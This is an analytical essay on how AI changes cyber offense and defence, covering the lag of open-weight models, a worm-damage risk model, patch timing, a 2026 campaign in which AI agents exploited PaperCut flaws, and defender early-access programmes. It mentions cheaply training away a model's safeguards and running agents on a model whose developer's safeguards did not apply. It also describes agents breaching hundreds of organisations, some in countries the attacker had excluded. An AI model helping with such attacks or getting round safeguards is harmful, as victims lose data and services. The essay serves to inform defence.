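Safeguards on the leading closed models keep a dangerous capability from attackers only until an open-weight model has it too, because a developer can't monitor or block people who have downloaded its model.

In July 2026 AISI estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. The open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. The Decoder points out that open-weight models are also much cheaper to run, so an attacker with a fixed budget can make more attempts.

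A lag in months is easier to interpret with AISI's doubling time. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that the best closed models can complete tasks

2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8 to 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8

times as long. That is a real advantage, but not a large one.

The lag probably also differs by skill. Kimi K3, for example, completed AISI's simulated company network but achieved none of the most serious exploits in ExploitBench. Attackers may therefore get a free model that can move through a weak network long before they get one that can write the most powerful exploits.

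Stephen Casper told Harvard Gazette that open-weight models generally stay about six months behind. He thought one might match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol "by around Christmas" of 2026. He also said that training away a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars at most, and that anyone can find about 15,000 uncensored models on Hugging Face. The number alone is a poor measure of the danger, because an uncensored model is of little use to a hacker unless it is also good at hacking.

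Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) in October. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major terrorist attack using AI and cyber, biological or chemical means may happen. An attack is "major" if it passes the casualty or damage threshold in the California and New York laws. In the interview about the paper, Casper said such an attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. He considers the protections available for closed models, including filters and user monitoring, quite effective when a company uses all of them.

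An attack through a well-protected closed model would prove him wrong. But after an attack, people may call any model that helped "poorly safeguarded", so for a fair test, someone would have to grade each model's safeguards in advance.

Smaller attacks give his view mixed support. The exploit_agent system relied partly on locally run models. But the criminal behind the 2025 extortion campaign and the GTG-1002 spies both used Claude, a closed model whose developer monitored it for misuse.

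### A model of harm from computer worms

Open-weight models matter most for attacks that many people would launch if they could. Halstead and Righetti studied one such attack, a data-destroying worm, which is malicious software that spreads from one computer to another by itself. In 2017, the worms WannaCry and NotPetya encrypted or wiped data around the world. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion.

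The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks could have been much worse. WannaCry contained an accidental "kill switch" that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers tried to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have caused around $100 billion in damage.

They argue that the main obstacle to making such a worm is what they call an elite exploit. It has to:

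- infect a machine without the user doing anything
- let the attacker run code from a distance
- give the attacker at least an administrator's powers
- work on more than 10 million systems.

The history of the 2017 worms supports this. That April, a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, and both worms used them within two months. The attackers evidently already had the other skills but lacked a good enough exploit.

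But Halstead and Righetti attribute recent major worm attacks to states, so the leak is weaker evidence that an individual could have done the rest. Better evidence about individuals comes from 1998 to 2005, when computer security was weaker and lone hackers regularly released worms that infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems.

The GovAI model combines three things: how many attackers are capable of making a worm, how willing they are to release it, and how much damage it would do. In a simplified version, if N people are capable and each has an independent chance w of releasing a worm in a given year, the chance of at least one worm is

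1 − (1 − w)^N.

Halstead and Righetti's main scenario assumes AI enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit alone in three months of full-time work. If "moderately skilled" means the individual professionals in the table of attackers, that is between 2,500 and 25,000 people. The following table shows the results for two invented values for willingness.

| Chance that each capable person releases a worm in a year | 2,500 capable people | 25,000 capable people |
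|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 2% | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 22% | 92% |

The risk can be serious even if almost nobody is willing to attack. But estimates of it range from 2% to 92%, depending on two numbers that nobody knows well.

To get better estimates, Halstead and Righetti and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters in rounds of 17 to 21 people. Participants compared the scenario with a baseline in which AI did not improve further. By default, they assumed the models were open-weight and had no safeguards.

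Under the risk model, the scenario would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major worm. When participants estimated the risk directly, their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year.

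Participants read an earlier version of the GovAI report before answering, so their broad agreement with it is weak confirmation. They disagreed a lot about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable the middle tiers of attackers were. The model also leaves out deaths, espionage and worms that use AI to change their own code after release, any of which could make the true harm larger than estimated. The estimates are most useful for their order of magnitude. They suggest this one type of attack could plausibly exceed the $1 billion threshold in the California and New York laws.

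The median expert expected AI to reach the scenario's level in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Both groups made their forecasts before Mythos Preview appeared, and Halstead and Righetti now consider the dates conservative. When they wrote, they did not think AI had reached that level, because Anthropic had not released a version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards. But they found it hard to rule out that an equally capable open-weight model would reach it.

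### Why finding a flaw does not fix it

Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws before attackers do. Google's Big Sleep, for example, has found flaws in the video program FFmpeg and the image program ImageMagick. Techzine's *Google's AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reports that Google kept the details confidential at first, as is normal practice, which gives developers time to prepare a fix.

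After someone finds a flaw, the software's maker has to confirm it, write a fix, check that the fix doesn't break anything and release it. Then every user has to install it. An attacker can skip most of these steps and needs only an exploit that works on machines without the fix. The fix can also lead the attacker to the flaw, as it did for exploit_agent.

The danger to a user who is slow to update can be put as a simple subtraction:

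days exposed = days until the user installs the fix − days the attacker needs to prepare,

or zero if the attacker needs longer than the user. Both periods start when the maker releases the fix.

| | Attacker needs 20 days | Attacker needs 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| User installs the fix after 30 days | 10 days exposed | 29 days exposed |
| User installs the fix after 7 days | Not exposed | 6 days exposed |

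If AI cuts the attacker's preparation from 20 days to one, a user who takes 30 days to install an update is exposed for 29 days instead of 10. If the chance of an attack is 1% on each exposed day, the chance of at least one attack rises from about 10% to 25%. Installing the update within seven days lowers it to 6%, less than the user's risk before AI. Faster updating can therefore make up for faster attackers, but only for organisations that can manage it.

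Hacktron, an AI agent built for security research, discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote support software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its publication, and five more followed within seven days, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Customers who took a month to update were worse off in the short term, but the discovery may still have done more good than harm, since attackers might have found the flaw themselves and used it before any fix existed.

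### The PaperCut campaign

The clearest example from 2026 involves PaperCut, a program that schools, companies and libraries use to manage printing. On 27 August its maker warned customers that attackers were breaking into PaperCut servers, and it later traced the attacks to two previously unknown flaws. The company released emergency fixes on 28 August and a second, stronger set later that day (Help Net Security, *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers*, 2026). Outside researchers had meanwhile found several ways around the patches.

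Many customers could not install either set of fixes without first upgrading to a newer version of PaperCut. The security company Huntress tracked about 2,500 PaperCut installations and found that 47% were running versions so old that no fix was available for them.

On 31 August an attacker who probably speaks Russian began using AI agents against the same flaws, according to GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet. The flaws were already public (n-days), and the attacker started from PaperCut's warning and fixes. The agents ran in OpenAI's coding tool Codex but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so the safeguards in OpenAI's models did not apply.

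The attacker went from an empty workspace to the first real victim in just under four hours. After launching the full campaign the next day, the agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. They eventually reached at least 440 servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

| How far the attacker got | Number |
|---|---|
| Broke into a PaperCut server | 440 |
| Took usernames and passwords | 280 |
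| Took secrets from the operating system or wider network | 147 |
| Gained full control of the organisation's network | 12 |

The attacker gained full control in only about 3% of cases. The agents may have struggled with the later steps, but GreyNoise also found that the attacker did not immediately follow up on every break-in. Where the attacker did gain control, it took between 5 and 144 minutes, so some of the other victims may have been lucky. The attacker's aim is unclear. Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) mentions selling the access to other criminals, stealing data or demanding a ransom as possibilities.

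The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, but the agents broke into organisations in several of them, including Russia and China. This could get a criminal who relies on the tolerance of the local police into serious trouble.

The dates are the most worrying part for defenders. PaperCut released its fixes on 28 August, and GreyNoise recorded the last break-ins on 2 September. A school that took seven days to install the fixes would have met a demanding target and still been too late. However, PaperCut had told customers on 27 August to limit web access to trusted addresses, and anyone who did so at once would have been much harder for the agents to reach. A web firewall also stopped the attack in at least one case.

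### More flaws found, and more exploited

One campaign can't show whether attacks are becoming more common. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers flaws published and exploited from January 2025 to August 2026. The number of flaws published each month doubled during 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Exploitation grew as well:

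| Flaws exploited per month | 2025 average | January to August 2026 average |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days (by subtraction) | 2.5 | 7 |

N-days account for about 60% of the increase. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to turn fixes and announcements into exploits quickly, as happened with PaperCut. The figures can't confirm this because they don't show which attackers used AI.

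The increase in zero-days is less certain. August had 22, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). An average of 11 a month over eight months means about 88 in total, so the other seven months had about 66, or between nine and ten a month. If zero-days arrived independently at the 2025 rate of eight a month, seven months would produce 56, give or take about seven. Without August, the rise could easily be chance. Google cautions that one attacker's campaign, or one company's schedule for publishing flaws, can change a month's figures considerably.

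The count also varies from year to year. Google found 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025*. A full year at 11 a month would bring 132, more than in any of those years. But these counts include only detected zero-days, and Google acknowledges that there may be others.

Steve Povolny, a researcher at the security company Exabeam, sees two possible reasons why zero-days have risen so little. AI may be good at exploiting known flaws but not yet at finding important new ones, or states and brokers may be finding many new ones and keeping them secret. He told ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) that he thinks the second is less likely, because so many researchers are looking for zero-days with AI. The tests of Mythos Preview make the first explanation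 less plausible for the best closed models, but most attackers may not have had access to models that good.

The doubling in published flaws is poor evidence of more harm, because attackers exploited only 0.23% of the flaws published in 2026. A rise in unexploited flaws may even be good news, if it means that defenders are finding flaws that have been there for years.

More worryingly, the number of exploited flaws that Google rates as high-risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026. That is about a fourfold increase in the monthly rate, from 2.3 to 9.4. The harm could have risen by much more or much less than fourfold, because one flaw may let an attacker into hundreds of schools while another affects a single company.

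The flaws found by AI are more serious on average. Half of those that Google thinks AI probably discovered would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. This may be more because researchers tend to use AI on important systems than because AI is better at finding serious flaws. Public records also miss many AI discoveries, because they have no standard label and cloud companies often fix flaws in their own systems without publishing anything. Google regards attacks on AI-discovered flaws as an early indicator, not yet an established trend.

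### Early access for defenders

AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak let selected organisations use hacking capabilities that the companies withhold from the public, so that defenders can find and fix serious flaws before attackers have a model that can find them.

If attackers have to wait for an open-weight model, AISI's estimate suggests a head start of 4 to 7 months. The difference between four and seven could matter a lot. Suppose a software maker needs 60 days to fix a flaw, and half of the remaining users install the fix in every 30 days after that. The share of users protected would be

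- after 120 days: 1 − 0.5² = 75%
- after 210 days: 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97%.

If defenders had a four-month head start, a quarter of users would still be exposed when attackers got the model. Three more months would protect most of them. But this assumes that everyone eventually updates, and the old PaperCut installations suggest that many will not.

Halstead and Righetti asked their participants about a similar policy, in which vetted defenders would get an unrestricted model four months before its open-weight release. Both the median expert and the median superforecaster thought this would reduce the risk from worms, compared with releasing the model to everyone at once. Several participants doubted that four months was long enough, and some thought the eventual release would undo much of the benefit. Participants also considered keeping the model closed and adding safeguards, and expected this to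 hold back less skilled attackers more than sophisticated ones.

The benefit of a programme like Glasswing or Daybreak depends on how many of the flaws it finds get fixed and how many users install the fixes. The number of flaws found is easier to publish than either of those figures, but less informative. A thousand reports could even be a burden if they all go to a few volunteers who maintain an open-source project.

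Automatic repair could help with part of this by shortening the time a software maker needs to write a fix. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which held its final in August 2025, teams used AI to make open-source software more secure. Google has developed CodeMender, which repairs code, alongside Big Sleep (The Decoder's *Google says it stopped a mass cyberattack* mentions both). But users still have to install the fix, and a hurried one may not work. PaperCut's emergency patches, for example, could be bypassed. Someone also still has to test an AI-written fix before putting it on a hospital's computers.

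The other weakness of restricted access is that it leaves most defenders out. On 27 August 2026, the day PaperCut issued its first warning, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed an open letter about the "limited window" for improving defences. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats* counted more than 100 signatories, and TechInformed later counted more than 150, including major banks and security companies.

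OpenAI's letter *A call for collective action on cyber defense* predicts that AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated within months. Its signatories urge governments to expand trusted access and to give hospitals, water utilities and local governments capable AI, authorised testing and practical help. The request suggests that existing programmes had not reached many of these organisations. The signatories also want AI companies to provide significant funding, especially for defenders of essential services.

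Many signatories sell AI or security products, so they would benefit if everyone followed the letter's advice. The advice is still sensible, and some of it costs the signatories money. But the letter is only a promise, and defenders can judge it better once the companies report how many hospitals and utilities received help and what they fixed.

### Whether attackers gain first

In September 2025, Withers thought AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers, mainly by letting defenders monitor more activity and respond in real time. He gave three reasons why this might change.

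One factor is cost, because the best AI results increasingly require a lot of computing and a defender has more to check than an attacker does. If a thorough search costs $1,000 per system, a company with 10,000 systems must spend $10 million to check them all, while an attacker can search ten of them for $10,000. This is less of a problem for shared software, whose maker can search once on behalf of every customer, than for each organisation's own settings and connections, which no one else will check.

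Withers also expected AI to carry out whole attacks at machine speed, leaving people little time to respond. His third reason was that attackers can tolerate unreliable AI more easily than defenders can. The PaperCut attacker's campaign continued even though its agents broke into systems in the wrong countries. If a defender's AI wrongly disconnected an intensive care unit, it could cause the harm that the AI was meant to prevent.

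In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments from earlier research that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. He also considered 48 propositions about cyber conflict from Jason Healey, Robert Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog, including that attackers have an overall advantage and that superiority in cyberspace is fleeting. Lohn concluded that AI would strengthen some of the arguments and weaken others, so there is no single answer to whether it favours attackers or defenders.

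Some of the arguments seem to conflict but apply to different stages of an attack. Attackers need only one success to get in, but they must get through every defence in whatever they do afterwards. The PaperCut agents got into 440 servers but took full control of only 12 networks, so the defences after entry still seem to give some protection.

Timing could also reconcile the two sides. Suppose a large body of software contains 10,000 undiscovered flaws. Programmers add 1,000 new ones each year, and defenders find and fix 10% of the existing ones, so the total stays the same. Then AI lets defenders find and fix 50% a year:

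| | Fixes published during the year | Flaws left at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Year 1 | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Year 2 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Year 3 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Long run | 1,000 | 2,000 |

In the long run, the software has 80% fewer flaws for attackers to find. But in the first year defenders publish five times as many fixes, and attackers can use each one to find the flaw on machines that nobody has updated. Attackers can therefore gain first, by exploiting these already published flaws (n-days), even while defenders are making the software much safer. The 2026 figures show twice as many published flaws and a rise in exploited n-days, as one would expect early in such a transition.

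They would also fit a less hopeful explanation. If AI helps people write much more software, with mistakes as frequent as before, there will be more flaws to find. With 5,000 new flaws a year instead of 1,000, finding and fixing half of all existing flaws each year would keep the total at its starting level of 10,000. Whether defenders gain in the end depends as much on checking new code before release as on fixing old flaws.

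### Old equipment and small organisations

Even if software becomes safer overall, not everyone will benefit. A factory may run a machine whose maker went out of business years ago, and a hospital may be unable to shut down a system long enough to update it. Where organisations can't install a fix without disrupting an essential service, the signatories of the August letter recommend other protections, with checks that they work.

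Lohn points out that small organisations can't afford large security teams or the most talented people, although they can still carry substantial risk. He also notes that state and local authorities manage much of America's critical infrastructure, which is so varied and extensive that it is hard to defend all of it well.

When some organisations improve their security, those that remain vulnerable could be attacked more often. Suppose criminals can attack 50 organisations a year and 1,000 are vulnerable, so each has a 5% chance of being attacked that year. If 900 of them become secure and the criminals keep attacking at the same rate, each of the remaining 100 has a 50% chance. Criminals might give up when good targets become scarce, but cheap AI agents make it easier for them to continue.

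Small organisations may have the most to gain from AI that does the work of a specialist they couldn't hire. They may gain even more from letting someone else run their software, because cloud companies often fix flaws on their own servers, without the customer having to install anything. PaperCut, for example, sells a cloud version, but attackers exploited the products that customers ran themselves.

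Moving to the cloud leaves fewer neglected servers but makes each supplier a more valuable target, like the online software company in Anthropic's September report. A small school is probably still safer with a competent supplier than with a server that nobody has updated for three years, provided the supplier can defend itself against attackers with similar AI.
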